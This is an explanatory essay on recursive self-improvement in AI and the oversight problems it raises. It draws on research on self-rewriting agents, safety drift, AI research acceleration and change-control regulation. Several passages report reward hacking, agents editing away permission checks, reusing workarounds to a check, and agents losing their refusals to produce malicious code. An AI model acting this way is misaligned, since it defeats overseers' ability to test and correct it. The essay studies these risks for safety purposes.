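After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark that requires fixing faults in existing software. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself finer editing tools and had learned to try a problem several times and have a model pick the best attempt. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved scaffold still did better than the original one, solving 59.5% of problems compared with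 19%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system in an isolated environment with time limits, monitored its changes and recorded each version's ancestry. They found no sign of harmful behaviour but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make a model's misbehaviour worse over successive generations, and that repeated self-changes could produce code that people can no longer follow. One of their experiments supports the first warning. They scored the system on fixing a fault in the underlying model, and after only two changes one version earned a perfect score without fixing it. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring code.

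### Rewriting the part that does the rewriting

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed step, written by people for coding tasks, to turn test results into instructions for the next change, so it could not change everything about how it improved. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that proposes changes and the part that does the task in one editable program, so that a version could rewrite both.

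Researchers tested a self-rewriting system on coding and three quite different tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In the typical run, the best agent predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of unseen papers, compared with 63% for a human-designed automated reviewer. The reward it designed for the robot also slightly outperformed the standard one.

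The researchers also tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They took the change-proposing part that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze it, and gave it 50 rounds to improve a basic mathematics grader. It typically raised the grader's accuracy from zero to 62%, while the original change-proposing part typically produced no improvement in 50 rounds. This comparison probably overstates the system's progress, because the basic grader scored zero only by failing to give its answers in the required format. Part of what evolved may simply have been a better ability to find and fix such faults, but that ability carried over to a task the system had never practised.

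Evolved versions wrote some components that nobody had asked for, including a tracker for scores across generations and a memory of what had worked. One entry in that memory recorded that version 66 accepted 94% of papers and had fallen to 52% accuracy, and listed an overcorrection in the previous version as the cause. This is the behavior one would hope for in a self-correcting system, but it worked because accuracy was being measured. If the same edit had also made the agent more likely to follow a malicious instruction, the tracker would not have shown it.

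In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let the program change the method for choosing parents or the scoring, which they said helped with stability and safety. In a side experiment, they let the system edit the method for choosing parents. The edited method did somewhat better than random choice but no better than the one people had written. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the researchers say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up. They also warn that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like isolation may not keep working as the systems become more capable.

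### When a test result expires

Each time a self-modifying system keeps a change, its earlier test results go out of date. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that testing every version's behaviour would not be enough, because a version can pass every test and still have become harder to correct. The paper describes a hypothetical learner that responds both to a reward for doing its task and to corrections from people. If it edits its own learning rule so that corrections count for less and less, it goes on behaving well in familiar situations, and people discover the change only when they need to teach it something new. The paper calls the ability to keep learning from correction "teachability", and proposes testing for it directly by giving each version the same small batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour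 shifts.

The evidence for this concern is thin so far. In a small artificial classification task, one copy of a model was trained up to a set limit and another well beyond it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the second gained about 12% less from the same batch of corrections. That difference is much smaller than the reported variation in each figure, and neither model edited its own learning rule. The experiment illustrates the concern but doesn't show that self-modifying systems behave this way.

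Their other argument is stronger because it needs no experiment. If a safeguard is part of the code that a system can edit, the system can change the safeguard too. Suppose an agent's program makes it ask permission before it deletes files. Asking takes time, so a version without that step finishes more tasks and scores higher, and more later versions are built from it. This can happen without the agent wanting to escape supervision. Wang and colleagues call an editable safeguard "another object of optimization". Wiener's 1954 constraints, the features that experience may not alter, work only if the machine has no means of altering them. The check therefore has to be somewhere the system cannot write to, such as a separate computer or an approval process run by people.

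An unsafe change also does more damage if later versions build on it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that happen to find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no trace of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work. A new model trained on records of that work may learn the workaround too, and deleting the skill would not then remove it from the new model. Gong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine single versions, the changes between them, long runs of changes, and whole families of descendants.

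### Two hundred small changes

Even very reliable changes add up. Suppose each kept change has a 0.5% chance of silently breaking some safety property, such as a refusal to write malicious software, and that the chances are independent. The share of systems with the property still intact after n changes is 0.995ⁿ. After 200 changes this is about 0.37, so nearly two thirds of the systems have lost it. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

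| Kept changes | Intact if each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the property | Intact at 0.5% | Intact at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 80 | 92% | 67% | 20% |
| 200 | 82% | 37% | 2% |

There are good reasons to doubt that the chances are independent, and they affect the result in different ways. Some designs may be much safer than others. If half the systems run no risk and the other half run a 1% risk with each change, the average is still 0.5%, but 57% of systems are intact after 200 changes. The failures are then concentrated in the bad designs, which is useful to know if people can identify those designs.

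Other kinds of dependence between changes increase the risk. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which each round builds on earlier results, so an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely. If the risk per change rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over the 200 changes, only about 13% of systems remain intact.

Selecting changes by score can also raise the risk. Suppose 0.5% of a system's proposed changes would break the safety property, and these changes tend to score well because an agent that never refuses finishes more tasks. If the system keeps 10% of the harmless changes and 40% of the harmful ones, it keeps about 100 harmless changes and 2 harmful ones out of 1,000 proposals. About 2% of the kept changes are harmful, four times the rate among the proposals, and after 200 kept changes hardly any system would still have the safety property.

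The calculation also assumes that nobody retests the systems. If people run a reliable test of the property after every 20 changes, and go back to the last version that passed whenever a version fails, the share of intact systems at the 0.5% rate never drops below about 90%. So people can manage the expiry of test results if they know which property to test and test for it often enough.

### Measured drift

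The losses of safety measured so far do not look like a series of independent accidents. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe as they trained themselves on their own exercises, and they call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". They also studied agents whose weights never changed.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder worked on software problems for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the experiment and 54.4% when given the saved summary. In another experiment, an automatic method improved a different coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

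The improved workflow asked the model for three answers and combined them into a final one, which looked harmless. But the researchers found that the combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, and for a request for malicious software, the most detailed answer is often the most harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine had developed a similar method, choosing among several attempts, because it helped with ordinary programming.

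Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases. The agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Self-training on exercises, by contrast, had eroded safety gradually. A yearly inspection could miss a sudden collapse, while comparing each version only with the previous one could miss gradual erosion.

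The remedies they tried were simple and only partly worked:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the remedy | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Tell the agent to treat memories as references, not rules |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | Tell the combining step to consider safety |

Some of the study's other figures are weaker evidence of drift. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a second task where security mattered, the result was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. One such tool removed names and phone numbers from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. But models also write insecure code when they are not improving themselves, and there is no figure from an earlier version to compare with. The study also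 used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products.

Gong and colleagues collect related findings by other groups. In one, false memories of having received permission led agents to take unauthorised actions. In another, a model passed a trait to a second model through training data that contained no visible sign of it. They caution that many of the studies show a single failure, not one that accumulates over rounds of self-improvement, and that several descendants with the same fault may have acquired it from a common cause instead of inheriting it. Chen and colleagues see a more consistent pattern across the literature, in which self-training works where something outside the system can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and deteriorates where nothing can.

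### Robots that improve by practice

Robots add another difficulty because practice changes the machine and its surroundings as well as the software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The arm might learn a recovery movement from a person who steps in, correct its internal model of what a firm grip feels like, or save a successful recovery to reuse. It might also change how it learns, for instance by choosing different attempts to practise.

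When a robot rewrites itself, testing the new version is harder than testing a program. A coding agent's answer passes or fails its tests, but a robot needs sensors or a person to judge whether it has gripped an object. If the sensors mistake a light touch for a firm hold, training reinforces the light touch, and the robot repeats it with real objects. Each trial also takes time and wears the hardware, and someone may have to put the objects back, so each version gets far fewer tests.

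Restoring a robot's earlier software does not repair a cup it has broken or a gripper that has worn smooth. As its parts wear, a robot can stop matching its test results even if its software hasn't changed, just as an old thermostat does when its sensor drifts. Wear can also weaken the safety filters that control engineers use, because a filter's calculation depends on what the actuator can do.

So far, robots have improved themselves only modestly. According to Luo and colleagues, adding data that robots collect by themselves often brings small gains that level off and sometimes reverse. Some robotic systems revise parts of their own learning procedure, but none of the physical experiments in the survey has shown that one round of revision makes the next round better. For now, the more pressing control problem is that these robots can break things while practicing.

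### How much can today's systems rewrite?

A sceptic can fairly object that most of this describes systems nobody has built. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents edited their scaffolds (tools, instructions and memory), but the underlying model was frozen and they could not change the scoring rules or their isolation. Chen and colleagues point out that people can inspect a scaffold from outside, and Ren and colleagues that changes to it are usually easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. In this respect, a self-editing scaffold is easier to govern than an ordinary trained network, because anyone can compare successive versions of its code line by line. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in two weeks, or about six a day, which a small team could read.

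There are also practical reasons to keep an outside check. Chen and colleagues report that researchers first hoped language models could correct their own reasoning unaided, but these attempts often made the answers worse. Researchers have since moved to loops that use an external signal, such as the result of running the code, to judge whether a revision is better. In most of the work surveyed, people still audit the outcome. Chen and colleagues think the greatest danger lies in the rare systems that also rewrite their own standard of success with nobody reviewing the changes.

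The sceptic is right about most current research systems, and the refund case supports the sceptic's argument, since the researchers found the cause in the logs. But they were looking for a safety failure, and a team that watched only the customer ratings would have seen the agent doing well. The improved workflow was also readable, but reading it would probably not have warned anyone that refusals were about to drop sharply. Being able to restore an earlier version helps only if someone notices the need to, which is the difficulty Wiener compared to ataxia.

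Chen and colleagues could see only what companies choose to publish, so it is hard to tell how common the fixed frame is outside published research. Developers can also choose to remove it. Zhang and colleagues kept scoring and selection out of their hyperagents' reach partly for safety, but they also list the fixed frame among their system's limitations and call letting agents modify it a promising direction for future work.

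## What changes when AI systems build their successors?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents rewrote the code around a language model, but a company's staff had decided how to train the model itself. AI companies now hand more and more of that work to AI systems. If AI systems did all of it, each model would build the next, and people who wanted to correct a mistake would have to find it before the next model inherited it.

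### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, five years after Wiener's paper in *Science*, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better ones. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

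Wiener advised that people's understanding should keep pace with the machine. Good instead expected people to fall behind, and relied on the machine to explain how they could control it.

### How fast would the loop run?

Good's argument doesn't settle how fast AI systems would improve. A better machine does research faster, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one may take more work than the last. The pace depends on which effect is stronger, as a simple model shows.

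Let A be the capability of AI systems and E the total research effort that has gone into them so far. Each doubling of E yields r doublings of A, so A is proportional to Eʳ. If AI systems do all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to their capability:

dE/dt = c·A

The constant c fixes the length of the first doubling of capability, here 12 months.

If r = 2, capability grows with the square of total research effort. Starting from 100 units of past effort, capability doubles when the total reaches 141 and again when it reaches 200. The second doubling needs 59 units of work, about 1.4 times the 41 needed for the first. But the AI researchers are now twice as capable, so if the first doubling took 12 months, the second takes only 8.5. If r = 0.5, capability doubles only when total effort quadruples, from 100 to 400 and then to 1,600. The second doubling needs four times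 as much work as the first, so at twice the speed it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

| Doubling of capability | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible in practice, so some assumption has to fail before then. At r = 0.5, the fourth doubling ends 15 years after the start, and people have longer to react to each new generation than to the last.

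The model assumes that AI systems do all the research, that a system twice as capable does research twice as fast, and that a new system starts work the moment it exists, although training a large model takes time. It also assumes that r never changes, although good ideas could run out or a new method could open up more. It leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress.

The model's most questionable assumption is that research depends only on researchers' effort, when they also need computing power to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, uses a simple formula that treats labour and computing power for experiments as about equally important (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Under her formula, four times as much labour with the same computing power only doubles the rate of research. In the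 model above, each doubling of capability would then speed up research by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. At r = 2, this just offsets the growing difficulty, so every doubling takes 12 months and there is no explosion. The doublings get shorter only if r is above 2.

AI helping to build AI can lead to explosive growth, steady growth or a slowdown. Predicting which will happen requires evidence of how much of the work AI does and how much faster the models improve as a result.

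### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes that work in detail. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure is somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

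Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

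In a more open-ended experiment on control itself, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the share of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which determine whether a high score is meaningful.

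Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The sample favoured the model because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

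OpenAI's figures are just as uneven. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 35% of assignments to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. The company warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

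People also still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to a person, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

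### Are the models improving faster?

Heavy use of AI does not prove that progress has sped up, since researchers could be producing more code and experiments without learning much more. METR tried to measure AI's effect on progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

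The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi quotes METR at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

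The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than its scores showed, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading.

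METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and has made few fully independent contributions so far.

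Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration would risk giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That reason is sensible for a company worried about a race, but it means Anthropic controls the best evidence on the speed of the loop.

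An earlier acceleration gives some grounds for caution about what caused the recent one. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, which created the index, finds that the best models began to improve about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step and with more use of reinforcement learning. Claude was then writing hardly any of Anthropic's code, so a near doubling can come from a new training method without any feedback loop. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling it measured should be on top of most of the earlier speedup. Still, if a new method explained part of the recent change, the evidence would probably be in the passages Anthropic removed.

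OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's late-2024 estimate of 14 points a year, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17% faster, although the periods differ and the comparison is rough. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, so very heavy use of AI may coincide with only a modest gain in the pace of progress.

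### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If each source used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so she squares these numbers to get the increase in labour, which is four to nine times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace, so her final guess is about ten times.

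Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The match is only weak evidence, because such self-reports tend to be too high and her estimate could easily be off by a large factor. If she is roughly right, AI already adds an enormous amount of research labour, but a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled progress.

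Both Cotra and thezvi point out that extending the present acceleration would lead to superintelligence, or to full recursive self-improvement, within about a year. That extrapolation holds only if the gains from each new AI system keep outweighing the growing difficulty of research, as they do in the model when r is large. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and was not confident.

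Work that only people can do would also limit the speed. Anthropic applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the process would be at most 10 times faster. At 99%, the limit would be 100 times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few per cent. A company that watched only the overall pace might see modest gains for years and then a sudden jump, though a shortage of computing power might prevent the jump.

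Anthropic thinks its present course leads to a future in which AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. It considers it less likely, but possible, that progress will stall for lack of a new idea or a shortage of chips and energy. It also warns that if AI systems come to design their successors with little human involvement, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control.

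### Warnings and doubts among researchers

In September 2026 a large group of researchers from universities and rival companies urged governments to prepare for that last possibility. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI summarises their paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The researchers argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. Each improved generation would then enlarge this workforce further. People might have "little to no oversight" of the process.

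Part of their evidence is a figure from Anthropic. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26% instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, the whole would be only about 1.35 times faster. AI also speeds up the remaining work by assisting people, so the real gain could be larger.

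The paper does not treat an intelligence explosion as certain. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists developments that, according to the paper, could prevent many of its scenarios, including shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. The paper argues for acting early because there would be little time left to respond if an explosion began, and this argument does not depend on an explosion being likely.

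In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and then at developing AI, but disagreed about the timing and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

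The company researchers may know more, since they can use models that nobody outside has seen, but they also work for firms that are betting on automation. The sample is no guide to opinion in the field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them for having worked on self-improving AI, and only 25 agreed to take part. The interviews also predate nearly all of the 2026 measurements, though these would not have settled the disagreement, which is about whether returns will hold up as AI improves, something nobody has measured.

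Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Holding the models back would give companies an advantage over competitors and save scarce computing power for research. But the outsiders who now find many of a model's faults would be unable to test these models.

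### When review becomes the bottleneck

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the slow step. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it.

OpenAI's figures suggest that checking AI agents' work could fill a researcher's whole working day. The agents run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. Spending ten minutes checking each of those hours would take a researcher more than seven and a half hours. Quick checks are not enough, because an assignment that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

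Companies can respond by slowing the agents down, checking less, or having AI do the checking. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a gain, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But if engineers add eight times as much code and the proportion of serious bugs stays the same, a reviewer that catches a third of them still lets through more than five times as many as before.

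An AI reviewer from the same model family as the author may also share its blind spots, and would then miss an error for the same reason the author made it. The review therefore adds less safety than it would between two independent people. Anthropic's bug figures do not measure this effect, because people wrote the code that contained the old bugs. The same weakness could affect other checks, since Claude also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded and compares Claude's research decisions with people's.

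People may also lose the understanding they need to step in. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge's plant operators had the same trouble when automatic control failed. Unlike those operators, the reviewers at an AI company are supposed to be the experts who understand how the machine works.

Companies also face commercial pressure to cut out slow human review. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that when people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control, because a company that reviews changes more briefly will move faster than a more careful rival.

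### Approving steps one cannot follow

Conitzer doubts that a person's approval means much once the person cannot follow the work. He considers a process in which people only supply more hardware or approve proposed steps, and AI does everything else. At some point they may find it hard to understand what is going on, but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. They would still formally be in the loop, but they would have lost the control that matters here, because they could no longer notice an error or say why a step should not go ahead.

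Conitzer compares a person approving an AI's design for its successor to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to disagree with a superhuman AI about an even more capable one. Conitzer gives no figures for how often judges overrule such programs, so the comparison is an intuition, not a finding. But the AI case is worse in at least one way, because a judge can question the defendant and read the file, while a person approving a new model's design might have little besides the AI's own explanation.

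His argument applies more to some steps than to others. People can approve a result without following how the AI reached it if they can check it independently. Anthropic's engineers do not need to understand each change that made the training code 52 times faster, because they can time the code and run the same correctness checks as before. Nobody has a comparable way to check that a new model will accept correction or that its goals are the intended ones. Højmark and colleagues needed an elaborate experiment to find out whose preferences o3 was following. So human approval can still control a successor's speed and accuracy while becoming a formality for its goals and willingness to accept correction.

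One popular proposal is to have AI do the safety research as well. If people can no longer keep up, AI systems would look for ways to keep the next generation aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want. Conitzer calls full automation of this research a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes it over is itself alignment work. That would be the last alignment work people do, and everything afterwards would depend on whether they got it right. He would still prefer some automated safety research to none. The agents that worked on supervising stronger models show that AI can help, but they succeeded at a task that people had defined and could score.

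Conitzer also took part in a working group, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to stopping an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so widely because the participants were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, and others a system that ran factories and robots by itself. Conitzer adds a third possibility, an AI whose reasoning people could not understand at all. Asking people for feedback on such a system might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. It is hard for people to predict what the process will do when they cannot agree on what they are trying to foresee.

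### Outrunning the designers

In Wiener's examples, as at Knight Capital, a machine acts faster than the person using it can respond. Its designers are slow too, but the machine stays the same while they study it. Investigators of the 737 MAX were examining the same software at the end as at the beginning. Even the X-15's controller, which adjusted itself in flight, was no longer changing while people tried to explain it.

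A fast loop of successors would take that time away from the designers and anyone overseeing them. If r = 2 in the model, the sixth doubling of capability takes about nine weeks, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven. By the time such an assessment was complete, the company would already have replaced the system it described with one more than twice as capable. The assessors could still learn something useful, but they could not correct the system before it had shaped its successor.

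A milder version of this delay has already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thinks the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. So nearly four months passed before an outside group could tell the public that the models might have crossed the threshold.

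The warning is also hard to interpret, however fast progress is. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra describes as twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR estimates that the pace has increased by a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Early in November Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. People can settle this disagreement only with several more months of scores on benchmarks that the best models have nearly exhausted.

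An error could also pass to the next generation through the training tasks. Suppose a model has learned to please its grader, and engineers ask it to build the tasks and graders that will train its successor. It might build graders that are easy to please because its own training rewarded that kind of work, even if it had no plan to deceive. The successor would then score well, and reviewers who relied on the scores would think it had improved. This case is hypothetical, but OpenAI's agents already attempt to build environments for training and testing models, with a success rate of only 29% according to the Russian-language article.

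For now, people can still intervene at several points. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) states that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The large training run is the most useful of these points, because it takes a lot of time and computing power and somebody has to decide to start it. But improving a system's tools and instructions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, can also make it more capable after training, without a large run that a person could refuse to start.

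## Do the safeguards made for earlier automation still work?

The decision to start a large training run is a checkpoint, where work cannot go on until a person agrees. Regulators have long controlled dangerous machines with a series of checkpoints. Engineers specify what the machine must do and under what conditions, then test the machine against that specification. A regulator examines the evidence and certifies that version. The maker then freezes the design, so that every copy in use matches the tested version, and asks for approval again before changing anything important.

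The 737 MAX went through this cycle twice. The first time, the cycle failed partly because Boeing did not keep the documents up to date with the design. The second time, after the crashes, it worked roughly as intended.

Testing a machine before approval assumes that it changes only when people change it. Developers can make a learning system fit that assumption by freezing its weights before the tests, but a frozen system can still become outdated. If a hospital uses a frozen program to look for tumours in scans and then buys a new scanner, the images change slightly, and the program may get worse although nobody has touched it. Retraining would help, but a retrained program is strictly a new and untested machine. If every version needs a full application, the maker will seldom retrain, and patients will get the outdated program.

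### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by approving some changes in advance. Under its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan should include the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, though some modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

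For the tumour program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a set of test scans. A version that falls short of this standard can still pass by luck. If a retrained version finds 88% of tumours on average and the test contains 200, it has about a 23% chance of finding the 180 it needs to pass. If the maker produces five equally weak versions and tests each on a fresh set of scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts as well as setting the pass mark.

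With these plans, the FDA lets one approval cover versions of a device that do not exist yet, but it does not let the device decide which changes to make. The plan works somewhat like the bound on an adaptive controller's gain, in that people agree beforehand on what is acceptable without knowing exactly where the system will end up. This is feasible for a device with one narrow purpose, but the maker of a general-purpose language model would struggle to write such a plan because it could not list the abilities that the next round of training might add.

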